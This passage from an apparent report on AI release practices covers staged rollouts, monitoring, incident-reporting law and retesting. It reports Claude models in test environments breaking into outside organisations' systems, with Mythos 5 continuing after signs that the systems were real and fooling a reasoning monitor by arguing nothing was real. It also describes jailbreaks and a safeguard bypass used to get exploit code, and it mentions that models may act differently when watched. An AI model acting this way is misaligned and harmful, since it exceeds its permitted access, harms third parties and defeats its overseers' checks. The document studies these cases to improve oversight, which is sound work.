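| 12 June | The US government barred foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic suspended them for everyone |
| 26 June | The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
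| 30 June | The government lifted its restrictions |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned with an additional safeguard |
| 7 August | Anthropic narrowed the biology safeguards |
| September | Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and allowed its users to look for software flaws |

The hidden safeguard made Fable 5 give less effective help to people developing rival frontier models, without telling them, instead of refusing or switching models. Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and believed it was the first time the company had announced such silent interventions. Anthropic later replaced the safeguard with a visible fallback, according to the system card's changelog for 11 June. A limited-access stage would probably not have exposed the problem, because users can't report a safeguard they don't know about. People were able to object because Anthropic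 had published a description of it.

The suspension followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The order covered only foreign nationals, but the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that it had done so before midnight. This is good evidence that a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, but also that it may have to cut off far more users than the order covers if it can't block one group separately.

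The case for withdrawing the model at all looks weak on Anthropic's account. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the order gave no specific details of the security concern, and that a narrow bypass shouldn't be enough to recall a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Every model the company later tested could write the same exploit code, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But the government has a different interest, and Anthropic can hardly be a neutral judge of whether its own model should be recalled.

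Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new safeguard now blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, at the cost of more false alarms during ordinary coding. It also points to a gap that a stopping rule should have filled, because neither companies nor governments had an agreed standard for how serious a bypass must be before they act. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on four questions:

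- How far does it take an attacker beyond what other available tools can do?
- How many different harmful tasks does it open up?
- How little effort does it take to turn into an attack?
- How easily can someone obtain it?

The Amazon technique would score low on the first question, since weaker models could do the same. It might score high on the third and fourth, because Anthropic describes it as mostly asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The draft therefore needs a rule for combining the scores. Multiplying them, for example, would give a very low combined score to a bypass that adds nothing to existing tools, while adding them could produce a false alarm.

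After the return, Anthropic widened access by allowing more uses rather than adding more users. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and estimated that waiting for a more precise safeguard would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update cut biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in the company's coding tool, partly because users could now look for software flaws, though not write exploits for them.

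In June, the Amazon researchers had mostly got Fable 5 to find flaws. Either the earlier rule was stricter than necessary, or Anthropic accepted more risk to help defenders. Starting strict was sensible either way, because a developer can loosen a safeguard later but can't take back an answer the model has already given. Each loosening is a new stage that the developer should check like any other.

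### OpenAI's graded access

OpenAI's programme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, grants access according to what people can prove about themselves. By April 2026 it was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access.

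OpenAI gives everyone GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, and gives verified defenders the same model with fewer refusals. A smaller group, including defenders of critical infrastructure, gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version trained mainly to refuse less rather than to be more skilled. In OpenAI's examples, the default model refuses to write a working exploit for a published flaw, the model with verified access writes one for testing on the user's own systems, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber will run the exploit against a live target.

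The two companies' approaches differ mainly in their order. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public until it had built new safeguards. OpenAI put the general model on sale two weeks before it offered the most permissive version to anyone outside the company. OpenAI's order gets a useful model to the public sooner, but safety then depends on the safeguards at the lowest level of access. If OpenAI had not fixed the universal jailbreak that UK AISI found for GPT-5.5, an attacker could have used it to skip verification altogether.

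Vetting also fails to protect a model if someone else gets into a vetted person's account. From 1 June OpenAI required individuals with access to its most permissive models to use account security that resists phishing (tricking people into revealing their passwords). It expects to broaden access as it gets better at verifying identity, at limiting each user to approved purposes and at monitoring misuse, but it has set no numerical thresholds for doing so.

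Neither programme is just a step towards full release. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the company still restricted its newest Mythos model to vetted organisations in November, but offered the public the same model, with stricter safeguards, as Fable 5.2. For skills that help both attackers and defenders, the restricted stage may last for as long as the model is available.

### What early users can't show

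Releasing a model in stages is good at revealing common failures and faults in safeguards, and it gives defenders time. It works less well when later users differ from earlier ones. Security teams looking for bugs rarely tell a model that they are suicidal, so nine weeks of Glasswing could hardly have shown how a Mythos-class model treats people in crisis. Anthropic's own tests found that Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. The company addressed this largely with standing instructions on Claude.ai, which don't automatically protect people who use the model through another company's app.

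Public release can also create new risks. The system card lists two that came with general access to Fable 5: the model might undermine research at other AI developers or decisions within governments. Anthropic would learn little about either from a trial with software companies.

A short stage can end before slow harms appear, but a staged rollout, unlike a single launch, gives the first users more time with the model than everyone else. If the 100,000 users in the plan above start 36 days before the general public, the developer can look for harm that takes 30 days to appear and still have almost a week to act before the last group joins. If one user in 1,000 came to serious harm by day 30, there would be about 100 cases in the group. Users might report only a few of them, so the developer should survey the group directly, including people who stop using the model. This works only if the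 model stays much the same, because the first users won't encounter a problem introduced by a later update any earlier than everyone else.

### What a rollback can't undo

After a rollback, the developer no longer serves the model, but attackers keep whatever they have learned from it. Competitors also keep any models they trained on its answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a safeguard against distillation partly because a distilled model might have no safeguards.

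A developer can't recall a model's weights, the file that makes up the model, after publishing them. Anyone can copy the file, run the model privately and train away its refusals. The rollback in the formula for harm before a stop therefore never finishes, and the developer's later discoveries can protect only people who choose to switch to a safer version. OpenAI published GPT-2's weights at every stage, so staging let it withhold the next size but not recall the sizes it had already released.

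A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can first run the model as a hosted service and go through every stage while it can still withdraw the model. It should also test the model with its safeguards removed, since some users will remove them. Publishing the weights needs stronger evidence than any earlier expansion of access, because it is the only step that nobody can reverse.

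## Monitoring after release

Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and reviewing evidence of a released model's behavior and its effects. It lets a developer observe what the model does instead of predicting it. Because far more people use the model than test it, monitoring can find failures too rare to show up in any test. But finding a hundred bad conversations among 100 million is hard, and a developer can have a record of a serious failure for months without noticing it.

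### Where the evidence comes from

| Source | What it can show | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automated review of conversations | Known kinds of failure, across all logged use | Kinds of failure nobody has described to the software |
| Random samples read by people | Common faults, including unexpected ones | Rare failures |
| User reports | Consequences in people's lives | Harm that people don't notice or don't mind |
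| Incident databases | Publicly known cases from many companies | Unpublicised cases, and how often failures occur |
| Studies that follow users over time | Slow changes in people, such as growing dependence | Rare harms, and people who drop out |

Automated review software can check every logged conversation, often by having another AI model read it, but only for the kinds of failure described in its instructions. People reading a random sample can notice failures that nobody thought to list. If they read 1,000 conversations a day, they will see a fault that affects 2% of conversations about 20 times a day, but a one-in-a-million failure only about once every 1,000 days.

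User reports come only from people who bother to write. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a CAISI report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), quotes a practitioner who warns that people will probably ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. Reports are therefore a poor measure of how common a problem is, but a sudden rise can still be informative. If users normally send 100 complaints a day about one topic, chance alone moves the number by about 10, so 150 in a day is worth investigating.

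People who have never used the model may also be the first to notice harm. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the July 2026 break-in days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. A smaller organisation with weaker security might not have noticed the break-in.

Incident databases collect cases from across the industry, but each uses its own criteria, and practitioners told CAISI that the databases depend heavily on news coverage. In the OECD's database, the AI-generated summary for *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) describes break-ins at three organisations between April and July 2026. Anthropic later disclosed another break-in from January, so the entry has the wrong count and starting date.

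Outsiders can do only part of this work. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) compares the access that different auditors typically have. A developer's own teams can examine everything, including the model's internals and training data. Regulators and trusted outside auditors usually see less, while independent researchers and users see only the model's inputs and outputs. The search for rare failures in conversation logs therefore falls mostly to the developer.

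### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose people have 100 million conversations a day with a model, and it fails badly in one of every million, or 100 times a day. An automated filter catches 90% of these failures and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless conversations. Each day it flags 90 real failures and about 100,000 harmless conversations, so only about one flag in 1,100 is real.

If each flag takes two minutes to read, a day's flags take more than 3,300 hours, a full day's work for about 420 people. The daily total is also almost useless for spotting a trend. If failures doubled overnight, it would rise from 100,090 to 100,180, but chance alone moves it by about 300 from day to day.

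A second review of the flagged conversations helps a lot. Suppose a more capable model rereads them and keeps 95% of the real failures and 1% of the false alarms. The table also shows what a third review with the same error rates would do.

| After | Real failures | False alarms | Share of flags that are real | Hours to read them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First filter | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% | 3,336 |
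| Second review | 86 | 1,000 | 8% | 36 |
| Third review | 81 | 10 | 89% | 3 |

If failures doubled, the daily total after the third review would rise from 91 to about 172, an increase too large to be due to chance. Reviewing in stages is also cheaper. If the more capable model costs two cents per conversation, rereading only the flagged conversations costs about $2,000 a day, while reading all of them would cost $2 million.

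The table is based on the assumption that the reviewers make mistakes independently. If the second reviewer flags the same harmless conversations as the first, far more false alarms will get through both stages. The reviewers can also miss the same real failures. Developers can reduce both problems by giving the reviewers different evidence, such as the model's written reasoning for one and a record of its actions for another.

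Grouping flags by user helps when a failure keeps happening to the same person. Suppose the 100 million daily conversations come from 20 million people who have five each. In a week, the first filter raises about 700,000 false alarms. If these are spread randomly across users, only about 130 people will get three or more. Now suppose the week's 700 real failures happen to 70 people, ten each, as they might if the model were reinforcing users' delusions. The filter would almost certainly flag every one of those people at least three times. A reviewer would then have about 200 users to check, about a third of them real cases.

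The same rule would miss every failure that happens to a person only once. False alarms also cluster by user in practice. If one user in 10,000 regularly writes violent fiction that sets off the filter, those writers alone add 2,000 harmless users to the list. Grouping works best alongside a separate check on single conversations that has a higher severity threshold.

All of these calculations need the filter's detection rate, which is hard to measure. In the example, the filter misses ten failures a day among the almost 100 million conversations it doesn't flag, so reading a random sample of those would almost never find one. A developer can instead run the filter on known failures. If it catches 45 of 50, its true detection rate is probably between 78% and 97%, provided the known failures resemble the unknown ones.

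UK AISI used this approach for an automated monitor that looked for models cheating in its evaluations. The institute revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples people had found by hand. Because the monitor could still miss cases, the institute treated the counts as lower bounds.

### Anthropic's search for unauthorised access

A serious failure can go unnoticed in a developer's records for a long time, as Anthropic found in 2026. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had reached the internet from security tests that should have been sealed off. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and had found three incidents by the next day. In each, a misconfigured test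 environment had left a Claude model connected to the internet, and the model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems.

The models were running without the safeguards of released versions, and their task was to attack a simulated target. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about how Claude behaves in ordinary use, but good evidence about how long such incidents can go unnoticed. The earliest of the three dated from April, so Anthropic had held the record of it for about three months before deciding to look, and the search then took about a day. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach by the time of its report had not noticed anything either.

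Anthropic used an AI agent to search for the relevant runs in the first scan, and the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that had also had internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while gathering records for METR, which was to investigate independently. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. By August, six to eight months had passed since the incident, and Opus 4.6 had been publicly available for about six months.

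In a March review of Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been public for weeks without major incidents. The January incident occurred before public release, so METR's description of that period may well have been right. But nobody at METR or Anthropic knew about the incident at the time, and a lack of known incidents supports a claim of safety only to the extent that someone has looked for them.

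After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. A first pass searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, which would have taken one person about 150 working years at two minutes each. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

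This is reassuring, though finding four known cases is a weak test of a scan's detection rate. A scan that catches only half of such cases would still find all four about 6% of the time. The wider search does fix the first search's main fault, which was leaving out relevant records. Before starting a scan, a developer should therefore list every place where it keeps records of a model's activity and have someone else check the list.

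Routine checks had been too limited to find the incidents earlier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It doesn't give the sample size. Three of the four incidents each happened in a single run, so a review of a random 10% of runs would have had a 10% chance of including each of those three.

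Interpreting the incidents took longer than finding them. In July, Anthropic considered them closer to operational failures than alignment failures, largely because the models had reasoned that they were in a simulation. After rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness. Mythos 5, for example, mostly kept going when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

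The same biased reasoning can mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event. They caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 one, because the monitor accepted the model's argument that nothing was real. Anthropic's new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught this kind of behaviour reliably. However, Anthropic built all these monitors after it knew what to look for, so they may do worse on a different kind of failure.

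### Obstacles to monitoring

CAISI's report suggests that many organisations would struggle to do as much. The report, by Rao and colleagues, draws on three workshops in April and May 2025 and 87 publications. It catalogues obstacles that practitioners and researchers described, but doesn't measure how often each one causes an organisation to miss a failure. Several of these obstacles match what went wrong at Anthropic.

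One problem is scattered records. When an AI system runs across many servers and services, its logs may be in several places and formats, and staff can easily leave some out of a search, as Anthropic did. When one company builds a product on another's model, neither company can see the whole system. The model's developer often doesn't know what customers use the model for unless they report it.

Human review also struggles to keep up when an organisation adds users quickly. Tired or hurried reviewers may start to assume that every flag is false. Anthropic found a similar problem in its training process, where human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the flags that automated monitors raised on faulty training environments. A manager could test for this problem by mixing a few known failures into the reviewers' queue and counting how many they catch.

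Practitioners also lacked agreed standards for what to measure, what level should trigger action and what to do when they found something odd. The correct answers needed to check a model's output often arrive late or not at all. Slow decline is especially easy to miss because detecting it takes extra logging and months of tracking. Some models may also behave differently when they detect monitoring.

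High costs and weak incentives make these problems worse. Monitoring long tasks by AI agents is expensive, and qualified staff are hard to find. Participants said there is little reward for reporting incidents and good commercial reason not to, such as avoiding legal liability and protecting trade secrets. The Decoder reports that METR has called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally using independent researchers. This would help with the missing standards, but companies with something to hide are unlikely to do it voluntarily.

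### Legal duties to report incidents

Laws can require developers to report serious incidents, though those passed so far are narrow in scope. The EU's AI Act already requires such reports, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out, and developers of the most capable general-purpose models must file them "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

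California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The RAISE Act's reporting rules are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), and CounselStack reproduces the reporting rules in SB 53.

| | EU | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status on 5 December 2026 | In force | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 |
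| Usual deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days | 72 hours |
| The clock starts when | The developer learns of its model's involvement (under the code) | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
| Most urgent cases | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure (under the code) | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

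In the most urgent cases, both states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. New York has been preparing to enforce its law. On 10 November it opened the portal where large developers must register by 1 January, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit a week later. A large developer that fails to report an incident can face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that, according to Public.Law's copy of *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*.

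The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. Under California's law, a developer's loss of control over a model counts if it results in death or bodily injury, according to National Law Review. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the state sets that bar at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services testified that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, Mission Local reported. Anthropic's incidents probably didn't meet it either, since the company has described no injuries. New York took some key definitions from California, so its shorter deadline may not lead to many more reports.

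OpenAI has since asked Congress to require prompt written notice whenever a model gets round security controls, according to The Next Web. Such a rule would apply even if no one got hurt, so regulators could learn of near misses. It would also produce many more reports, so the government would need staff to sort them.

Even a wide definition would not solve the problem that Anthropic's search exposed, because the duty to report begins only when the developer learns of an incident. If these laws had covered the January incident, the reporting period would have started in August. That delay of at least six months is far longer than the 12-day difference between California's deadline and New York's. A deadline that starts at discovery also gives developers no reason to search harder. Lawmakers could address this by requiring a minimum level of monitoring and having outsiders check it. Illinois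 has taken a step in that direction with SB 315, which takes effect in 2027. Infobae reports that the law includes independent audits of compliance.

Outside evaluators will learn little from these reports at first. New York exempts them from its public-records law and will publish only anonymised, combined information, starting in January 2028. California's first report to its legislature is due on 1 January 2027. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to carrying out laws like SB 53, argues that the state still needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November California published recommendations for further legislation, including continuing oversight of developers.

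### What monitoring can't recover

A conversation log ends when the user closes the window, so a developer may find bad medical advice in it but can't tell whether the user followed the advice or became ill. To learn that, the developer needs surveys, medical records or complaints that somebody can trace to the model. Harm is even harder to detect when it is small and spread over many people. If a model made a million people slightly worse at checking facts, no single transcript would show a failure and no one would have an incident to report.

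Developers and employers can't monitor all use of a model. A business customer's contract may forbid the developer to keep its data, and an employee may use a personal account that the employer can't see. If failures are more common in unmonitored use, the monitored part will look safer than the whole. A developer that reports a failure rate should therefore also state what share of use its monitoring covers, as forecasters should for a simulated deployment.

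A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot see what people do with the model on their own machines. Companies that host such models for others could monitor their own services, and incident databases may record the worst cases. But someone who wants to misuse a model can avoid both by running it privately.

Developers may also lose some of the evidence they have now. The UK's AISI interviewed 25 experts for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) and identified more than 20 ways current oversight could get worse. For example, many monitors rely on a model's written reasoning, but future models might reason in internal states that people can't read. The experts disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant. Few developers routinely track the properties that oversight relies on, so some of the loss could go unnoticed.

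Without access to a model's reasoning, developers could still monitor its actions, but they would often notice problems later. The reasoning may show that the model intends to look for a password before it starts searching, while the record of its actions shows only the search. Developers can prepare by regularly testing how many known failures their monitors catch with the reasoning hidden. If the monitors catch far fewer than they do with the reasoning visible, they depend heavily on evidence that developers might lose.

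Neither finding a failure nor rolling back a release undoes the harm already done. Live monitoring can prevent some of that harm by stopping a model partway through. Anthropic's incidents took 10 to 34 hours of active work per run, so even a monitor that needed an hour to react might have stopped some of them in time. In ordinary chats, a live filter with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would interrupt 100,000 harmless conversations a day in the earlier example, so a developer may have to reserve live blocking for the most dangerous actions.

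### Privacy

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and many would object to a company's staff reading what they wrote. If they expect someone to read it, they may stop asking for help when they most need it. Stored conversations can also leak, or a court may demand them. Removing names doesn't always protect users' privacy. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that the times and details in an incident report can help someone identify a user, and that tools for detecting personal information often miss sensitive material such as sexual stories.

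More accurate filters can reduce the intrusion. In the earlier example, a person who has five conversations a day has about 1,825 a year. If staff read everything the first filter flagged, they would read almost two of that person's harmless conversations a year. If they read only what the second review also flagged, they would read a harmless conversation from about one user in 55 each year. After a third review, that would fall to about one user in 5,500. Software would still scan every conversation, which some people will find objectionable in itself.

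Other tools let staff see patterns across conversations rather than the conversations themselves. Anthropic's Clio, one of the systems Rao and colleagues discuss, uses a model to summarise conversations with identifying details left out, then groups similar summaries and describes each group. It omits groups that are too small, since a description of three people's conversations might reveal who they are. This works well for learning what people commonly use a model for, or noticing that a new problem has become widespread.

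Monitoring that reports only aggregate patterns works much less well for rare failures, because a rule that hides small groups also hides rare failures. If a tool reports a pattern only after it has affected 500 people, a failure that affects 100 new people a day would appear after five days, but one that affects one new person a day would take more than 16 months. For severe harms, a developer probably has to let a few authorised staff read individual conversations. The developer can limit the intrusion by removing names first, recording who looked at what, and deleting harmless conversations soon after review.

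Grouping conversations by user intrudes more on privacy, because the developer has to link one person's conversations over time. The developer could replace each account name with a random code that changes every month. Reviewers could then spot someone in a week-long crisis without knowing who it was, but someone would need a way to reverse the code before the company could offer help. Changing the code monthly would also hide any harm that takes longer than a month to develop. For those harms, a study of volunteers who agree to share their conversations is easier to justify, though it will include far fewer people.

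## Retesting when the model or its surroundings change

Monitoring can show that failures are rising, but it often can't show why, and it can't reveal a dangerous ability that nobody has used yet. Testing the released model again can help with both, even if its weights haven't changed, because a test never measures the weights alone. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that what a frontier system can do depends on its context, prompts, tools and the other software it works with. All of these can change during a deployment.

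### Changes by the developer

Anthropic changed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 three times within 60 days of its release. By August, the model was more resistant to the technique Amazon's researchers reported, and turned away fewer biology questions, than launch-day tests would have shown.

Changes to memory matter too, as ChatGPT's safety summaries of earlier chats showed. A new tool can make a new kind of failure possible. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking required a web browser, so tests without one would not have revealed it.

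### Changes in use

Suppose 1% of conversations are about a personal crisis, and the model fails in one in 100 of these but in only one in 10,000 of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it fails about 20 times. If crisis conversations grow to 5% of use, it fails about 60 times, although the model hasn't changed. If the original test covered both kinds of conversation, the developer could calculate this from the old results, and would need a new test only for uses that the original left out.

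Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4's deployment with conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment and with later ones from GPT-5.4's own. Switching from the first set to the second changed GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour by at most about 2.5-fold. Some of this change may come from the earlier replies in each conversation, which different models had written. The team expects use to shift for many reasons, including world events, the season and new connections to other companies' software.

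The team also found that misbehaviour typically varied more within one deployment than between models. Above the 75th percentile, the pattern reversed, so the largest changes came with new models.

Chance, as well as OpenAI's changes to the system prompts, may explain part of the variation within a deployment. The GPT-5.2 sample had about 200,000 conversations over seven and a half weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week if evenly spread. A behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would turn up about three times a week on average, but could easily occur once in one week and five times in the next. The data are still a good reason to retest during a deployment, but they can't reliably show how quickly results go out of date.

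### Ability gained after release

A model can become more capable in practice when people build better scaffolds for it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes two weeks of concentrated work on one leading model's scaffold. Staff rewrote the model's instructions, improved its tools and changed how it handled long tasks. The model's score on a set of cybersecurity tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and it needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate.

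The institute found a larger effect on SWE-bench, a public benchmark of software engineering tasks. In late 2024, the best scaffolds built by outsiders raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best model in a basic scaffold. Historically, even the strongest new models in a basic scaffold did not match the previous generation in its best one. Software written after release can therefore add as much ability as a new model, and a developer that tests only new models will miss that gain. The gap has since narrowed, but the institute can't tell whether scaffolds now matter less, the benchmark has become too easy or scaffold builders haven't caught up with the newest models.

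### Attackers who learn from one another

Attackers can reuse attacks that others have found. The UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards against biological misuse on two models released six months apart. Its experts defeated the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes, using a publicly known flaw. The second model took them more than seven hours because they had to develop a new attack. If someone published that attack, others could defeat the second model's safeguards much faster until the developer fixed the flaw.

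More recently, the institute needed six hours of expert effort for GPT-5.5 in 2026. These figures come from different models, so they show how much safeguards vary rather than how quickly any one of them weakens. To measure that, someone would have to attack the same model again months later.

Developers also learn, and can repair the safeguards on a model they host. They can't repair those on a model whose weights they have published, so its resistance to attack can only fall. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that better scaffolds or new attacks may require new safeguards even if the model's own abilities stay the same.

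### A fixed set of tests

A developer can choose a set of tests at release and repeat them every month. Running the same tests in three set-ups helps find the cause of any change.

| Set-up | What a changed result would suggest |
|---|---|
| The original instructions, tools and attacks | A change in the hosting software, the grader or the model itself |
| The product as people use it now | An effect of the developer's changes to prompts, memory, tools or safeguards |
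| The best scaffolds and attacks now available to outsiders | Users or attackers can get more out of the model than they could at release |

The first set-up can be useful even when the weights are fixed, because a difference in hosting software can matter, as it probably did in OpenAI's deployment simulations.

Each round of testing needs enough runs to detect a change that matters. If a model fails in 1% of runs, an evaluator needs about 2,300 independent runs in each round for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. For the same chance of detecting a rise in a model's success rate from 25% to 35%, the evaluator needs about 330 attempts in each round.

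Frequent testing also produces false alarms. With 20 separate measures and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone will cause an average of about one per round. If the developer repeats any test that raises an alarm, using fresh runs and a precisely measured baseline, a false alarm will remain in only about one round in 20.

A fixed set of tests can't cover new uses, so the developer should also replay a sample of recent conversations. It should keep the fixed tests private, since a model with web access could look up published answers.

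### Triggers for a full evaluation

Some changes call for retesting before the next monthly round. A developer can decide in advance what will trigger further tests, as in this example with illustrative thresholds.

| Trigger | Example threshold | What to test first |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | Any tool that lets the model act outside the chat | Misuse of the tool, before users get it |
| Change in use | A sensitive topic's share of conversations doubles | Recent conversations on that topic |
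| Incident | One confirmed severe failure, in this model or a similar one | The same situation, with variations |
| Gain in ability | A rise of 10 percentage points on a test of a dangerous skill | That skill, with the best available scaffold |
| Better attacks | Experts need less than half as long as at release | Safeguards wherever a bypass could do great harm |

The first test might take a few days. The developer should then run a full evaluation unless the result shows that the problem is narrow and already fixed.

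The size of the gain in ability that should trigger a retest depends on how close the model was to a dangerous level at release. Suppose the developer would require stronger safeguards at a score of 60%, and the model scored 45%. A rise of 10 points would use up two-thirds of the 15-point margin. If the model had scored 52%, the same rise would take it past 60%, so a smaller gain should trigger a retest.

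As in a staged rollout, one named person should be able to restrict the model while these tests are under way, and someone else should be able to do so when that person is away. If the concern is a new tool, they could switch it off or limit it to vetted users until the evaluation is finished, without withdrawing the model.

### What the EU and the companies require

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out the retesting rules in the EU's code of practice. Developers that sign the code must report each model's risks to the EU's AI Office and explain why those risks are acceptable. They must also state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. Anthropic sets its own rules in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose latest version took effect on 8 July.

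| | EU code | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Regular update | At least every six months for a developer's most capable models on the market, with exceptions | A risk report every three to six months on all publicly deployed models |
| Events that require an earlier update | Anything that materially undermines the case for the model's safety, such as changed abilities, tools or use, a serious incident, or better test methods | Public release of a significantly more capable model, or discovery that an internal model poses significantly greater risks |
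| Deadline after such an event | Before release for a deliberate change to the model; otherwise a reasonable time | 30 days for an internal model |
| Review of the rules or their use | At least every 12 months | About once a year, by an outside party |

The EU's triggers match the reasons test results go out of date better than Anthropic's do. Under Anthropic's policy, a new tool for an existing model doesn't by itself require an early analysis. A risk report can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. If the next report comes six months later, a change made just after the first cut-off date could go about seven months without appearing in a report. Anthropic may well analyse the change sooner, but the policy doesn't require it to.

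Anthropic's regular reports cover more models than the EU's six-month update, which applies only to a developer's most capable models. A model may lose that status within months while millions of people still use it. Developers are also exempt from the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed, but they can't be sure that abilities haven't changed without testing them. The exemption also doesn't take new attacks into account. The general trigger should still apply if new attacks make the safeguards much weaker and the developer notices.

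OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says only that risk assessment "may" take place after deployment, using evidence from monitoring and incidents. Under OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework, new data can reopen an old assessment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version.

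The companies also differ in who decides. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployment decisions and makes the final judgement on each risk report jointly with the chief executive. At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders can recommend more tests or stronger protections, but the company's leadership decides, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under the EU code, developers assign at least one executive who isn't also responsible for research or products to monitor risk management, although they may show in other ways that responsibilities are clear.

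Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks in 2025. The median overall score was 18%, and Anthropic had the highest at 34%. Only Anthropic's framework described a dedicated risk officer in detail. Three others mentioned a similar role, but OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's did not. The researchers found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. A company could avoid this problem by replacing a promise to retest "as appropriate" with a promise to retest before adding any tool that can send email.

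These rules also leave out many of the harms that build up with use. Anthropic's policy covers catastrophic risks and the EU chapter covers systemic ones, so neither would necessarily require a retest for flattery or emotional dependence. A developer needs to set its own triggers for retesting for those harms.

The EU code is voluntary, but the law behind it is binding. The European Commission could begin enforcing that law for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Models released before August 2025, such as o3, have until August 2027 to comply.

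### Whether a retest has changed a decision

The clearest published case of retesting is GPT-6 Astra, though the retest came before release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability, the higher of its two thresholds. After more evaluations, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached that level, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra was the first model designated Critical, which requires stronger safeguards during development and before release.

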